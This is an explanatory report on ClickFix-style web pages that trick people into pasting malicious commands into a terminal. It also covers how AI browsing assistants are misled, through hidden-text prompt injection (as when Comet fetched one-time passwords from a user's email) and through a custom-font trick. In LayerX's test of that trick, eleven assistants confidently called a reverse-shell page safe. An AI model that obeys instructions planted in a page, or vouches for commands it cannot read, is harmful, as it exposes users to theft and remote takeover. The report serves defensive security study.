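# Web pages that use AI browsing assistants to get people to run malicious terminal commands

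## Web pages, browsing assistants and terminal commands

In a scam that security researchers call ClickFix, attackers build web pages that trick visitors into giving them control of their computers. The page displays a terminal command, a typed instruction that the operating system carries out with the user's permissions. It tells the visitor to copy the command and where to paste it, and gives a reason for doing so, often that this will prove the visitor is human or fix some fault.

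A wary visitor to a web page can now ask an AI about a command before pasting it into a terminal. A browsing assistant is an AI chatbot, built into a browser or able to fetch pages, that answers questions about a web page. An agentic browser has an AI that can also click, type and download for the user. Either one can make the visitor more likely to run a malicious command. It may call the page safe because it never received the command, or it may recommend the command because hidden text on the page contains instructions to do so. Both failures are possible because the text that software extracts from a page can differ from what a person sees on the screen.

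### From source to screen

A web page arrives as text. HTML, the web's markup language, contains the words and labels them as headings, paragraphs, links or buttons. CSS, a separate set of style rules, sets each part's size, colour and position. *Render-tree Construction, Layout, and Paint* (Grigorik, 2014) describes how the browser combines the two. The browser turns the HTML into a tree of elements, the Document Object Model (DOM), and the CSS into a tree of rules. It merges these into a render tree, which holds only the elements that will appear, then works out each element's size and position and draws the pixels. Scripts can rewrite the DOM before anything is drawn, as web.dev's *Understand the critical path* notes, so the live page may contain much that the original HTML file did not.

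The page source is the text and code of a page as software reads it, including the DOM. The rendered page is what appears on the screen. A style rule can remove an element from the render tree, which hides its words from the user but leaves them in the DOM, where a program can still read them. The browser still lays out and paints letters that are one pixel tall or the same colour as the background, but users don't notice them.

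A computer stores text as character codes, one number for each character, and a font holds the drawn shapes, or glyphs. Microsoft's *cmap*, part of the specification for OpenType fonts, describes the table a browser uses to look up the glyph number for each code. Software that reads only the codes does not use this table. By convention, the code for "a" leads to a drawing of an "a" in nearly every font, but symbol fonts have long used ordinary letter codes for arrows and little pictures. A website can also supply its own font, which gives the site's owner some control over what the codes look like.

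A mismatch is any difference between what the assistant reads and what the user sees. Most mismatches are innocent. For example, menus stay collapsed until someone clicks on them, and careful developers write image descriptions for blind users' screen readers to read aloud.

### How an assistant takes in a page

The simplest way for an assistant to read a page is to fetch it again. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes a tool that retrieves the text at a web address and passes it to the model. The tool doesn't run a browser, so it doesn't support pages that scripts build after loading. It cuts off text beyond any length limit the developer sets, and sometimes returns a stored copy that is older than the live page. The user may also be logged in to a site that shows the tool only what logged-out visitors see. In an informal test reported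 in *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, rhyannonjoy found that a long tutorial came back as a title, a preview notice and a menu placeholder, though Claude recognised that the body of the tutorial was missing.

An assistant inside the browser can start from the page the user has open. According to Google, Gemini in Chrome uses the current tab by default and can take in up to ten open tabs. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists page context and web addresses from Chrome among the data that Gemini may collect. Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built, includes a component that converts live pages into a form other software can use. Chromium's *Annotated Page Content (APC)* explains that this component works from the browser's layout tree, the counterpart of the render tree above, and not from the DOM. It therefore omits elements that a style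 rule has removed from display. Text in the same colour as the background is in the layout tree, so it should be included, but the component also records the size and colour of text, which a later check could use. The component currently leaves out audio, video, scripts and two kinds of drawn graphics. One of these is the canvas, an area that a script paints directly and that can hold words which exist nowhere as text.

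Browsers also keep an accessibility tree, a condensed version of the page for screen readers that lists each element's role and label. It is far shorter than the HTML. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) draws on a year of running a commercial browser agent and describes a form field for a weight in kilograms that took more than 100 lines of HTML but only two entries in the tree. The tree's quality depends on how well the site labels its elements. Vardanyan found unlabelled buttons even in well-known form builders, and pop-up layers that the tree presented in a confusing order. *Region4Web* (2026), which describes a method for grouping the tree's contents, reports weaker cues on canvas pages and pages with poor markup. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* says embedded video and frames from other sites also often have no useful entry. The tree records text as character codes, regardless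 of the shapes the font gives them.

A screenshot is the only way for an assistant to read a page that starts from the rendered version. It shows how the page looks with its fonts and colours applied, but leaves out anything below the bottom of the window. The model also has to read words and find buttons from pixels, and Vardanyan reports that vision models often miss small targets, such as calendar cells.

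Many systems mix these routes. The web agents in *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark that also covers phone and robot agents, receive raw HTML, a screenshot and the accessibility tree together. Anthropic gives Claude access to the tree, the visible text and screenshots, and advises developers to have it read the tree before taking a screenshot. It can be hard to tell from outside which mixture a product uses. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* told website owners that the company's Atlas browser interpreted pages through the labels made for screen readers. Vardanyan tested Atlas in October 2025 and thought it behaved like an agent working from screenshots. Both may have been right. OpenAI has since shut Atlas down, as its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported a closing date of 9 August 2026, with the agentic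 features moving to the ChatGPT desktop app.

Makers of browsing assistants often have them read pages as short text, because a language model takes in its input as tokens, chunks of a few characters each, and every token adds expense and delay. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) compared input sizes on WorkArena, a benchmark of office chores such as filling in forms and sorting lists. Its pages run from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens of HTML. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the agent, the average input for a single step was as follows:

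| What the model received | Tokens per step |
|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 6,720 |
| Accessibility tree and screenshot | 7,446 |
| HTML | 56,653 |

These figures are a good reason for a maker to avoid full HTML, but a much weaker reason to leave out the screenshot, which added only about 700 tokens. Anthropic says that reading the accessibility tree of a typical page often uses fewer tokens than a screenshot, but this depends on the length of the page and how the model counts images. There are other reasons to prefer text. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) used only the accessibility tree, partly because more models can use it and because it gives the same input on every run.

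Makers also used to argue for short text because long pages confuse the model, but that argument now looks weaker. In the WorkArena tests, GPT-5.1 completed 55.8% of tasks from the accessibility tree and 73.3% from the longer HTML. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, did worse with the HTML, completing 27.6% of tasks compared with 46.4% from the accessibility tree. Today's leading models are stronger than either, so the main reasons to trim pages are probably increasingly price and speed.

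Trimming a page can also remove information the model needs. In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) compared ways of cutting HTML down before the model reads it. On WorkArena, a pruning program they had tuned for the benchmark made each step 2.2 times faster and kept 84% of the original success rate. Whoever writes such a filter has to guess in advance which parts of a page will matter. A filter tuned for office forms might remove an odd block of text that is actually an attacker's command.

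### What a terminal command can do

Browsers prevent a web page from looking through the visitor's documents or starting a program on its own. To get around these limits, an attacker needs a flaw in the browser, and such flaws are hard to find and soon fixed. An attacker can avoid needing one by getting the user to run a terminal command. The terminal is a window for typing instructions to the operating system, and on Windows the Run box accepts them too. Once the user presses Enter, the computer treats the command as one the user meant to run.

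The command can then do more or less what the user can do, including opening files, copying them elsewhere and deleting them. It can also download a program, run it, and set it to start again at the next login. Changes to protected parts of the system usually require an administrator's approval, but a thief often doesn't need it, because a person's documents, browser data and wallet files are mostly in that person's own folders. A single line can be enough to download and run a longer program from the attacker's server, so even a careful reading of the line may reveal very little about what will run.

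A common payload in these attacks is an infostealer, malware that collects passwords, login sessions, files and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to the attacker. When someone signs in to a website, the browser stores a session token that keeps them signed in. An attacker who copies that token can often get into the account without the password or the code from the owner's phone.

A reverse shell is a connection from the victim's computer through which an attacker can issue commands. It is called "reverse" because the victim's computer starts the connection. Attackers use this approach because routers and firewalls commonly block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones. A reverse shell can let a person look around the computer and decide what to do next, whereas an infostealer typically takes what its author programmed it to take.

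### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in outside content and that an AI model treats as an instruction. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker controls some of what the source provides but has no authority to direct the agent. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with the first systematic account of the indirect kind.

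The attack works because the model receives the user's question and the page's text together, as one sequence of tokens. It has to infer from context and training which instructions come from the user, and it sometimes gets this wrong. Anthropic has trained Claude to resist instructions in page content and runs classifiers on what the browser returns, but it still warns developers that Claude "sometimes follows instructions found in page content even when they conflict with yours".

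The planted text can be visible, since hiding it only keeps the user from noticing. *LoginTrap* (2026), a study of phishing-style attacks on web agents, lists ordinary page text, HTML structure, accessibility data and drawn images among the ways to get instructions to an agent.

### What the user sees and what the assistant reads

A web page can show the user a readable command while the text that reaches the assistant omits it or contains it only as gibberish. If the user asks whether the instructions are safe, the assistant may find nothing wrong and say yes. An assistant's statement that an unsafe page or command is safe is a false reassurance. In December 2025, LayerX, a browser-security company, obtained false reassurances with a custom font and instructions that led to a reverse shell. LayerX connects its technique with prompt injection, but this kind of false reassurance can occur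 without anyone giving the assistant an order, because the assistant only has to read the page incompletely and answer with too much confidence.

At other times the assistant reads something that the user does not see. Vardanyan recounts how the security team at Brave, a rival browser maker, attacked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The team hid instructions in a page, using methods such as white text on a white background. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Comet carried out the hidden instructions, which included fetching one-time passwords from the user's email. Because Comet could act, the attack needed nothing more from the user. If an assistant can only talk, the hidden text must get it to recommend a terminal command that the user will run. The user may never have seen anything suspicious on the page, and first sees the command as advice from the assistant.

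## How a deceptive page persuades someone to run a command

ClickFix works without AI. Microsoft, which published an analysis of the technique in August 2025, first saw it between March and June 2024, in emails from an attacker it tracks as Storm-1607. In May 2024, one campaign sent tens of thousands of emails about payments and invoices to organisations in the United States and Canada. Each email carried an HTML file that opened as a picture of a Word document with an error box on top. Clicking the box's "How to fix" button copied malicious code to the clipboard, and the box then explained how to open Windows Terminal and paste the code in.

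### From arrival to paste

Attackers who use email now mostly send a link, which may redirect through several other sites before reaching the ClickFix page. Attackers also use adverts. In April 2025, people who pressed play on certain free film sites opened a scam page in a new tab, and one such page used ClickFix to install Lumma Stealer, a widely used infostealer. Microsoft estimated that the adverts could send tens of thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands, of visitors to scam pages in a single day.

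Attackers also break into legitimate websites. Storm-0249 switched from email to this method in March 2025 and may have broken in through flaws in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. The real page appears for a moment before a fake check replaces it, and the address bar still shows the correct address, so visitors have good reason to think the check belongs to the site.

The page then gives visitors a pretext for running the command. Early ClickFix pages imitated the Chrome browser's crash message or a notice that Word Online was missing an extension. More recent ones copy the CAPTCHA tests that websites use to keep out automated visitors, particularly Google's reCAPTCHA and Cloudflare's Turnstile. Some pages offer a reward. One imitated the chat service Discord and asked visitors to verify themselves to join a server.

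When a visitor clicks on the fake check, the page copies a malicious command to the clipboard. On one page that Microsoft analyzed, ticking a box marked "Verify you are human" started a spinning animation and ran a script that copied the command. Ordinary "copy" buttons use the same browser function. Browsers generally let a page write to the clipboard once the visitor has clicked on something, and ticking the fake checkbox counts as that click. The visitor sees the animation but no sign that the clipboard has changed.

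The command can sit in a script rather than appear on the page, and some attackers scramble their scripts or load parts of them from different servers. A browsing assistant that works from the page's text may therefore receive only the instructions for pasting.

The page then presents its instructions as the remaining steps of the check. The visitor is usually told to open the Windows Run box, paste and press Enter. The Run box takes at most 259 characters, which is enough for a command that downloads a longer program. Attackers often add a reassuring phrase to the command, such as a statement that the user is not a robot, followed by an invented verification number. Someone who glances at the box before pressing Enter may notice only the phrase. Attackers also break up or encode the rest of the command, so that even someone who knows a little about commands would struggle to read it.

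The command most often leads to an infostealer, and Lumma appeared to be the most common one in Microsoft's investigations. Other commands install tools for controlling the computer remotely, or loaders, which are programs that bring in more malware. The malware can take several steps to arrive. In a campaign that began in May 2025 with a fake Portuguese tax authority site, the pasted command downloaded a script, which wrote a second script, which downloaded a third. The third checked for antivirus software and scheduled a restart, after which another file was supposed to deliver Lampion, an infostealer that looks for banking details. In the case Microsoft examined, Lampion never arrived because the attackers had disabled the line of code that would have downloaded it.

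These pages also target Mac users. One campaign, which Microsoft traced back to late May 2025, impersonated the American cable company Spectrum. Its Mac command kept asking for the system password until the user typed the right one. It then used the password to get past a macOS check on downloaded files and ran an infostealer called AMOS. The page mistakenly showed Windows instructions to Mac users, though it copied the correct Mac command. In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) described another Mac campaign that spread AMOS and a second infostealer, MacSync, through a large group of look-alike web addresses.

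### Why download and attachment checks often miss it

Much of the protection against malware examines files as they arrive. Email filters scan attachments, browsers check downloads, and antivirus programs scan new files on the disk. A ClickFix page gives the visitor only a piece of text. When the visitor runs it as a command, a tool built into the operating system downloads the malware. On Windows this tool is usually PowerShell, which administrators use every day to run scripts, so an organisation can't always switch it off.

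Microsoft found that ClickFix payloads often load directly into memory and run inside a trusted Windows process, so the malware may never be saved as an ordinary program file. In the film-site campaign, the attackers also gave their scripts extensions such as .mp3 and .mp4 to make them look like music or video.

Security software can still catch the attack by watching what programs do. If PowerShell starts, contacts an unfamiliar server and runs whatever comes back, that is suspicious even if the user typed the command. According to Blackpoint Cyber's *Defending What Attackers Already Trust* (2026), defenders stopped many of these intrusions early by spotting such sequences. But in early 2025, Microsoft's analysts were seeing thousands of devices a month on which a user had run a ClickFix command, even though this type of software was active.

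### The fake Social Security statement

A campaign in June 2025 began with emails from a genuine Brazilian domain that the attackers had compromised. The emails appeared to come from the US Social Security Administration and told recipients there was an issue with their social security statement. The links at the bottom led to the agency's real social media accounts.

The main button, "Download Statement", led to the attackers' site through a Google Ads address. This helped the email get past security filters. Many employers teach people to hover over a link and check where it goes before clicking, and the Google Ads address defeated that check too.

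The site closely copied the agency's home page, but its address ended in .es, the country code for Spain, which a careful visitor could have noticed. A CAPTCHA pop-up covered the page, with a blurred image of the real site behind it, and most people would probably have looked at the pop-up first. By the end of its fake verification steps, they had run a PowerShell script that downloaded and started ScreenConnect.

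ScreenConnect is a legitimate program that lets support staff control a computer remotely. Antivirus software is less likely to flag it than to flag known malware, yet it could give the attackers full control of the computer.

Few people would expect a government agency to ask them to run a script to read a statement. The email contained a request to visit a website, and the request to run a script appeared only once they were there, in a pop-up, as part of a security check that seemed to have little to do with the statement.

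### TerminalFix and the return to the terminal

TerminalFix is Microsoft's name for a variant of ClickFix that sends the visitor to Windows Terminal or PowerShell instead of the Run box. The Storm-1607 emails had already used Terminal in 2024. In a 2025 analysis, Microsoft suggested that attackers had moved to the Run box because Terminal can display a warning when someone pastes several lines at once.

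By February 2026 some attackers had gone back to using Terminal. The Hacker News (2026) reported on a campaign that month in which the page gave visitors a keyboard shortcut for opening Terminal and used it to install Lumma Stealer. Microsoft said attackers chose Terminal because it blends in with administrators' normal work and "appears more trustworthy to users". The company has since added that long, multi-line scripts are more likely to run successfully there. Attackers may also prefer Terminal because commands pasted into it don't go into the Windows history of Run box commands, which investigators search for signs of ClickFix. It's less clear why the warning that apparently put attackers off in 2024 doesn't put them off now.

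Microsoft's *TerminalFix campaign deploys reverse tunnel through multistage intrusion* (August 2026) describes a campaign against organisations in several industries. The visitor opens a legitimate website that the attackers have compromised. The real page appears briefly, and then a copy of Cloudflare's check covers it, with the logo, checkbox and spinner. Clicking the check copies a PowerShell command, and the page explains how to open Terminal or PowerShell and paste it.

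The deception continues after the user presses Enter. The command clears the window and prints a cyan message that a Cloudflare verification is starting. It then downloads and launches the attackers' files in the background, and finishes with a green message confirming that the user is not a robot. The Run box can't show these messages because it closes as soon as the command starts. In Terminal, the victim sees the result that the page promised and, believing the check has succeeded, has little reason to call the IT department.

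The downloaded files include a genuine Windows program with a valid signature and a malicious code library with the same name as one the program needs. Windows looks for the library in the program's folder first, so the trusted program loads the attackers' code. That code downloads three images with more malware hidden in their pixel values, including one file split between two images. The malware sets itself to restart at login and every 60 minutes.

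It then surveys the organisation's network, looking up who the administrators are and testing which servers respond, including database, backup and mail servers. Finally, it downloads the Python programming language from its official site and uses it to run a tunnel, an encrypted outgoing connection. An ordinary reverse shell gives an attacker control of one machine, but with this tunnel the attackers could also connect through the victim's computer to any machine it could reach on the internal network.

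Microsoft warns that attackers with this kind of access typically go on to steal data and deploy ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. Microsoft didn't observe either in the attack it analysed. The warning is still reasonable, because the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2026) found ransomware operators still relying on ClickFix-style methods in the first half of 2026.

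The fake check had hardly changed since Storm-0249's pages of March 2025, which also copied Cloudflare and briefly showed the real site first. Most of the changes were to what happens after someone pastes the command.

### Why people go along with it

Microsoft says ClickFix succeeds because people tend to solve minor technical problems themselves and complete routine checks. It also thinks attackers count on most targets not knowing what the Run box is for. These explanations are plausible, but they are the judgement of analysts who looked at the pages, and Microsoft did not test them on visitors.

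The CAPTCHA is probably the cleverest part. Real CAPTCHAs ask people to do strange things, such as picking out traffic lights or copying warped letters, and rarely explain why. After years of this, people may find a request to press some keys and paste something only slightly stranger than usual. A CAPTCHA also makes visitors prove something to the website when they should be suspicious of it.

Borrowing Cloudflare's brand helps the deception because Cloudflare's checks appear on a huge number of unrelated websites, so people don't find it odd to see one on a site they have never visited. A fake bank login page would look out of place almost everywhere except on a copy of the bank's site.

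Each step is also small. The visitor ticks a box, presses two keys, pastes some text and presses Enter. None of this feels like installing a program, which people know to be careful about. The page doesn't need to use the word "command" either. By the last step, the visitor has done most of what the page asked, and stopping would mean giving up the film or document they came for.

Some of these scams use urgency. An unpaid invoice or a problem with a benefit statement gives people a reason to hurry, and a page can add a countdown to leave less time for doubts. People in a hurry are also less likely to ask a colleague or a browsing assistant whether the instructions are safe. But urgency doesn't seem to be essential. The people on the film sites had no deadline and weren't worried about anything. They wanted to get past the check to watch a film. Curiosity about what is behind the check may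 lead people to follow the instructions, just as fear does.

Deceptive pages also exploit people's habit of pasting commands from help pages. Many legitimate software projects tell users to install their programs by pasting a line into a terminal, and many users do so without understanding it. Telling people never to paste a command from a website is therefore good advice for most, but useless for programmers. ESET (2026), an antivirus company, reports that ClickFix has spread beyond fake CAPTCHAs to AI-themed help pages, browser extensions and sign-in pages for cloud services, and some attackers have used shared AI conversations as lures.

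It is hard to say how much each of these techniques contributes. Microsoft says attackers use the Run box because people don't recognise it, and Terminal because people trust it. These could both be true, since a programmer and an office worker might fall for different things. But if unfamiliarity and trust can each explain why a technique works, these explanations don't help much in working out why any particular person ran the command.

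The public figures don't settle the matter either. The thousands of devices a month in early 2025 show that many people run the commands, but not what share of visitors do. Dividing them by the number of visitors that the film-site adverts delivered wouldn't give that share, because the two figures cover different people and the adverts also led to other kinds of scam. Microsoft's (2025) Digital Defense Report gives click-through rates of 54% for phishing emails written with AI automation and 12% for standard ones, but it has no such rate for pasting a command. To find out whether a countdown or a Cloudflare logo makes a difference, someone would have to show comparable groups of people different versions of a page and count how many followed the instructions.

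The attackers may already have some of this information. Some ClickFix pages report the status of each infection to a Telegram channel or a web server, so their operators can see which lures work. Which lures they choose is therefore weak evidence of what works. Recorded Future's *ClickFix Campaigns Targeting Windows and macOS* (2026) identified five clusters of activity that had different themes and infrastructure but relied on the same human-verification lure. The attackers may use the fake check because it works better than anything else they have tried, or just because it is the easiest to get hold of.

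### Ready-made pages

Attackers can pay for a tool, called a builder, that makes ClickFix pages for them. Since late 2024, Microsoft has found several people selling these builders on hacker forums, typically for $200 to $1,500 a month. The buyer chooses a template, such as Google Meet, a Google CAPTCHA or Cloudflare, and a language, such as German or Portuguese, and the builder produces the page and the command. One seller also offered a builder that would open a harmless PDF after the victim ran the command and detect the virtual machines in which security researchers often study malware.

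Other sellers offer only a page, the source code or a command, for a one-time payment of $200 to $500. Many builders are guaranteed to get past antivirus software. Buyers have no evidence for this beyond the seller's claim, but the builder doesn't have to get past antivirus software every time if they can send enough visitors to the page.

These kits also make some old warning signs less reliable. A buyer who doesn't speak Portuguese can still get a page in Portuguese, with a layout carefully copied from the original.

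### How common ClickFix has become

ClickFix was the most common way in among attacks reported in the year to June 2025 by Defender Experts, a service in which Microsoft's analysts watch for attacks on customers' systems. It accounted for 47% of the service's notifications, according to Microsoft's Digital Defense Report. Phishing came second with 35%, and password spraying, which means trying likely passwords on many accounts, came third with 10%.

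ClickFix's 47% share shouldn't be applied to all cyberattacks, because the same report gives lower figures from Microsoft's incident response team, which investigates breaches. In the team's breakdown for that year, social engineering accounted for 10% of cases, phishing for 6% and drive-by compromise, in which visiting a website leads to infection, for 4%. Even if all those cases had involved ClickFix, the total would be only 20%. In another 20% of cases, the team couldn't identify how the attackers got in. Elsewhere the report attributes 28% of breaches to phishing and social engineering combined, which is also well below 47%. The gap may exist because analysts who monitor a system catch many attacks early, while an incident response team sees the ones that have already done serious damage.

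In its report on the first half of 2025, ESET (2025) found that ClickFix had risen by more than 500% and accounted for nearly 8% of all the attacks it blocked. Only phishing was more common. This doesn't contradict Microsoft's much higher figure of 47%, because ESET counts every attack its products block, whereas Microsoft counts only those its analysts thought worth reporting to a customer.

ClickFix detections have continued to grow, rising by 108% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, which ESET counts as December 2025 to May 2026 (ESET, 2026). This is a half-yearly rise, though people sometimes quote it as a yearly one. A detection is an attempt that ESET's software recognised, so some of the increase could come from better recognition, and the number of victims may have grown more slowly.

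The blog saltdata gives a higher figure. It says the security company Huntress found ClickFix behind 53.2% of malware loader activity. If correct, that is a share of one category of malware, not of all attacks. The ten main takeaways of Microsoft's next Digital Defense Report, which covers the year to June 2026, don't update the 47%. They list ClickFix-style social engineering, phishing and impersonation as techniques that "remain effective", but give no percentage for any of them (Microsoft, 2026).

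## Commands the user can see and the assistant cannot read

In December 2025, LayerX tested whether a custom font could keep browsing assistants from noticing malicious instructions on a web page. It built one demonstration page and asked eleven assistants about it, and all eleven said the page was safe. LayerX published the results in March 2026.

### The demonstration page

Visitors to the page saw a message in large green letters promising an "easter egg", a hidden extra, from the video game BioShock if they opened a terminal and typed two lines. Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) reproduces the message, which began "Would you kindly", a phrase that controls the hero in the game. A fan might well have taken it for a joke. The first line started Bash, a program that accepts typed commands, and the second opened a reverse shell. Bash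 comes with Macs and most Linux systems but not with Windows, so the commands would normally have failed on a Windows PC.

Most of the page source, by contrast, was fan fiction about the game, in plain English. The source contained no readable command, but it did include a block of apparently random letters and digits that resembled base64, a common way of writing computer data as text.

LayerX made a font that drew characters as other characters. The page's style rules shrank the fan fiction to one pixel and gave it the background's colour. The block of gibberish stayed at a readable size, and the font displayed it as the green message. A suspicious visitor who zoomed in and highlighted the parts of the page that looked empty would have found only nonsense, because the font scrambled the fan fiction.

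None of this required a script, so turning off JavaScript would not have helped. It did not require a flaw in the browser either, because browsers are supposed to draw whatever shapes a page's font contains.

### How a font can change the words

*Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (2025) points out that an attacker's font can display the character code for "a" as "b", "c" or anything else. The paper uses fonts for the opposite purpose, to plant hidden text for an AI to read.

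Suppose a font draws q as t, m as e, x as a, j as v, and a as k. A page that uses this font contains two "words", and a style rule hides the first of them:

| What the assistant reads | What the font draws | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| jam | vke | nothing, because the text is tiny and matches the background |
| qmx | tea | tea |

The assistant would conclude that the page is about jam and that "qmx" is a stray bit of code, while the user would see only the word "tea". LayerX's page did the same thing with far more text. Anyone who has the font file can undo the swap by looking up each character, but an assistant that receives only the page's text doesn't have the font.

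Criminals were using this trick years before browsing assistants existed. Proofpoint's *Phishing template uses fake fonts to decode content and evade detection* describes a kit, which the security company first saw in May 2018, for imitating a major American bank. The page source contained scrambled text that a custom font made readable on screen. Sapaden, Dalla and colleagues found the same method on fake DHL parcel-tracking pages that asked for card details, as described in *Phishing Campaign Leverages WOFF Obfuscation and Telegram Channels for Communication*. Their company's software detected more than 100 addresses hosting such pages from December 2020 onwards. These attackers wanted to get past security scanners, many of which search a page's source for known suspicious text.

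LayerX added fan fiction as a decoy, which gave the assistant coherent text to describe. On the older phishing pages, scrambled text replaced the ordinary wording, which would look odd to anyone who read the source. An assistant that summarised LayerX's page as harmless fan fiction would have been right about nearly all the text it received.

### What the assistants answered

LayerX tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, along with five less widely used products: Dia, Fellou, Genspark, Leo and Sigma. It asked each assistant, as a wary visitor might, whether the easter egg instructions were safe to follow. According to LayerX, every assistant confidently replied that the page posed no security concern, and in many cases encouraged the user to carry on. LayerX then asked questions designed to help the assistants find the trick, but none of them found it.

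The assistant encouraged the user to follow instructions it couldn't read, so it had no basis for recommending them. It presumably inferred from the user's question that the page contained instructions, and based its recommendation on the harmless story it had found. If it had replied that it could find no instructions on the page, the user, who could see them, would have had a good reason to stop.

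### How much the test supports

LayerX's test supports a much narrower claim than the one in its summary, that a simple custom font can "compromise every AI system in the market". A footnote limits the claim to "non-agentic" assistants, which LayerX defines as those that fetch and parse a page's HTML but don't fully render the page or analyse how its fonts map characters. Such an assistant could hardly have read the instructions on this page. It is more interesting that all eleven called the page safe when they could have said that part of it was unreadable.

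An assistant that works from screenshots should read these commands more reliably than one that works from the page's text. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a screenshot-based web agent that came second in a 2026 competition. Han found that some ordinary websites use custom fonts to disguise digits. Their page source contains rarely used character codes, which only the site's own font draws as numbers. WebFovea normally reads the screenshot, where the digits look normal. It also has a small tool for checking a figure against the page's text, and this tool replaces each disguised character with a question mark. On one site, the disguised characters made up only 3.5% of a line, but they were the figure the agent needed. Han wasn't testing malicious pages, but a command in large green letters should be at least as easy to read from a screenshot as a number in a table.

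Screenshots do not fully solve the problem, however, because a model can receive the same picture as the user and still read different words in it. Mixfont, a digital font company, has made lettering that people and AI models read differently. Dezeen's *Decoy Font by Mixfont* (2026) shows an image that says "SLEEP EARLY" in bold, fuzzy letters. When someone asked Gemini 3.5 what the image said, its answer began with "BINGE". Creative Bloq's *This optical illusion font was created to baffle AI* describes an earlier attempt, Ghost Font, which forms words from moving dots. Its creator, Eric Lu, said that neither Claude Fable nor GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra could read it. These are a font maker's showpieces, and a person might struggle to copy a command accurately from fuzzy or moving letters.

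LayerX also tested only one page, so the result may have depended on the fan fiction, the amount of gibberish or the playful pretext. LayerX reports no comparison page with the same instructions in an ordinary font. If the assistants had objected to such a page, it would be clear that the font made the difference. They probably would have objected, because the reverse shell command is well known, but the test doesn't show this.

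LayerX doesn't say how many times it asked each assistant, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Even if an assistant failed ten times out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate would extend down to 72%. The same answer from all eleven assistants is still strong evidence that the problem was common in December 2025, but it is weak evidence of how often any one of them would fail.

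LayerX also did not measure what real visitors would do. For the attack to succeed, a visitor has to want the easter egg, ask an assistant about it, believe the answer and type the commands correctly. Nobody knows what share of visitors would complete all of those steps, or how many of the people who typed the commands would have done so without asking an assistant.

LayerX, which the internet infrastructure company Akamai has since bought for about $205 million (Akamai, 2026), also had a commercial interest in the result. It sells browser security to businesses, including tools for controlling how employees use AI, and alarming findings about AI in browsers help sell such products. This commercial interest is a reason to discount the sweeping language in the summary, but a much weaker reason to doubt the mechanism, since LayerX explained how the page worked and published its web address,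 so other people could check.

Nobody seems to have published such a check. SC Media's *Novel font-rendering attack prevents AI assistants from detecting illicit code* summarises an article by another news site, BleepingComputer, about LayerX's report. Malwarebytes repeats LayerX's list of assistants without retesting them. All of this coverage goes back to one company's tests, so the amount of it can make the finding look better confirmed than it is. The tests are also a year old, and LayerX says Microsoft has since fully addressed the issue, so the result for Copilot at least may be out of date. Most of the other makers LayerX contacted rejected the report, according to the company.

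### Later tests on documents

The closest later evidence comes from documents. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) tested PDF files that show a person one thing and give an AI another. A PDF can include a table that maps each code in the text to a character. If an attacker changes the entry for "R" to "A", the page still shows an "R", but software that extracts the text gets an "A". This was one of 25 such tricks they identified. Some used fonts, and others hid text or changed its order.

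The researchers tested the tricks on seven commercial AI services through each company's official developer interface. They asked for either a summary or the answer to a question whose answer was visible on the page. They tried each variant of a trick ten times on each service and counted it as working if the service gave the attacker's version at least once. On each service, at least 12 of the 25 tricks worked, and 21 worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

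When a trick worked on a service, it usually worked consistently. In the question-answering tests, the trick worked at least once in 100 combinations of trick and service, and in 96 of these it worked at least eight times out of ten. Liu and Ming also ran a control, which LayerX's test lacked. They removed the tricks from the documents but kept the visible text and the questions the same, and the attacker's version never appeared in 1,260 runs.

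These repeated, controlled tests show that AI services regularly accept extracted text that contradicts the page. None of them involved asking whether a command was safe, so they don't measure how often an assistant would give a false reassurance.

Liu and Ming also found that how a document reached the model mattered more than which model it was. The same 15 tricks worked on three Claude models of very different ability, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. On GPT-5.5, 18 tricks worked, three fewer than on GPT-5.4. The three that stopped working all placed text off the page or made it vanishingly small, while changing the character table still worked. A more capable model may therefore be no better at resisting these tricks if it receives the same misleading text.

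Gemini's results varied most with the route. Through the developer interface, 12 tricks worked on Gemini 3. In Google's web chat, none worked in a one-page document, probably because the web chat was working from images of the pages, and none worked at 80 pages. At 120 pages, with the trick on the last page, 21 worked, and the service did not tell the user that it had started reading the document differently. Cost is one likely reason for such a switch. According to *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026), which examines the same gap in Office documents, extracting text costs roughly a hundredth as much as having a model read rendered pages.

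This makes LayerX's list of eleven names harder to interpret. "Gemini" could mean the web chat, the assistant in Chrome or a developer's product built on the model, and these may read the same page in different ways. Anyone who repeats the test will need to record the model, the product and how the product obtained the page.

A stronger assistant might also decode the command. In 2026, Tritium, which makes software for legal documents, disguised the text of contracts with a custom font and reported the results in *Noroboto*. The first version used the same substitute for each letter throughout the document. ChatGPT 5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, treated this as a simple cipher and broke it. It also found a second way to decode the text, using letter names that Tritium had accidentally left in the font file.

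Tritium then gave each letter four possible substitutes and chose among them at random. This seemed to defeat the simple codebreaking, but the leading agents still read the document by turning it into an image and extracting the words from that. Tritium thinks a document entirely of gibberish gave the agents a strong enough signal to try something else.

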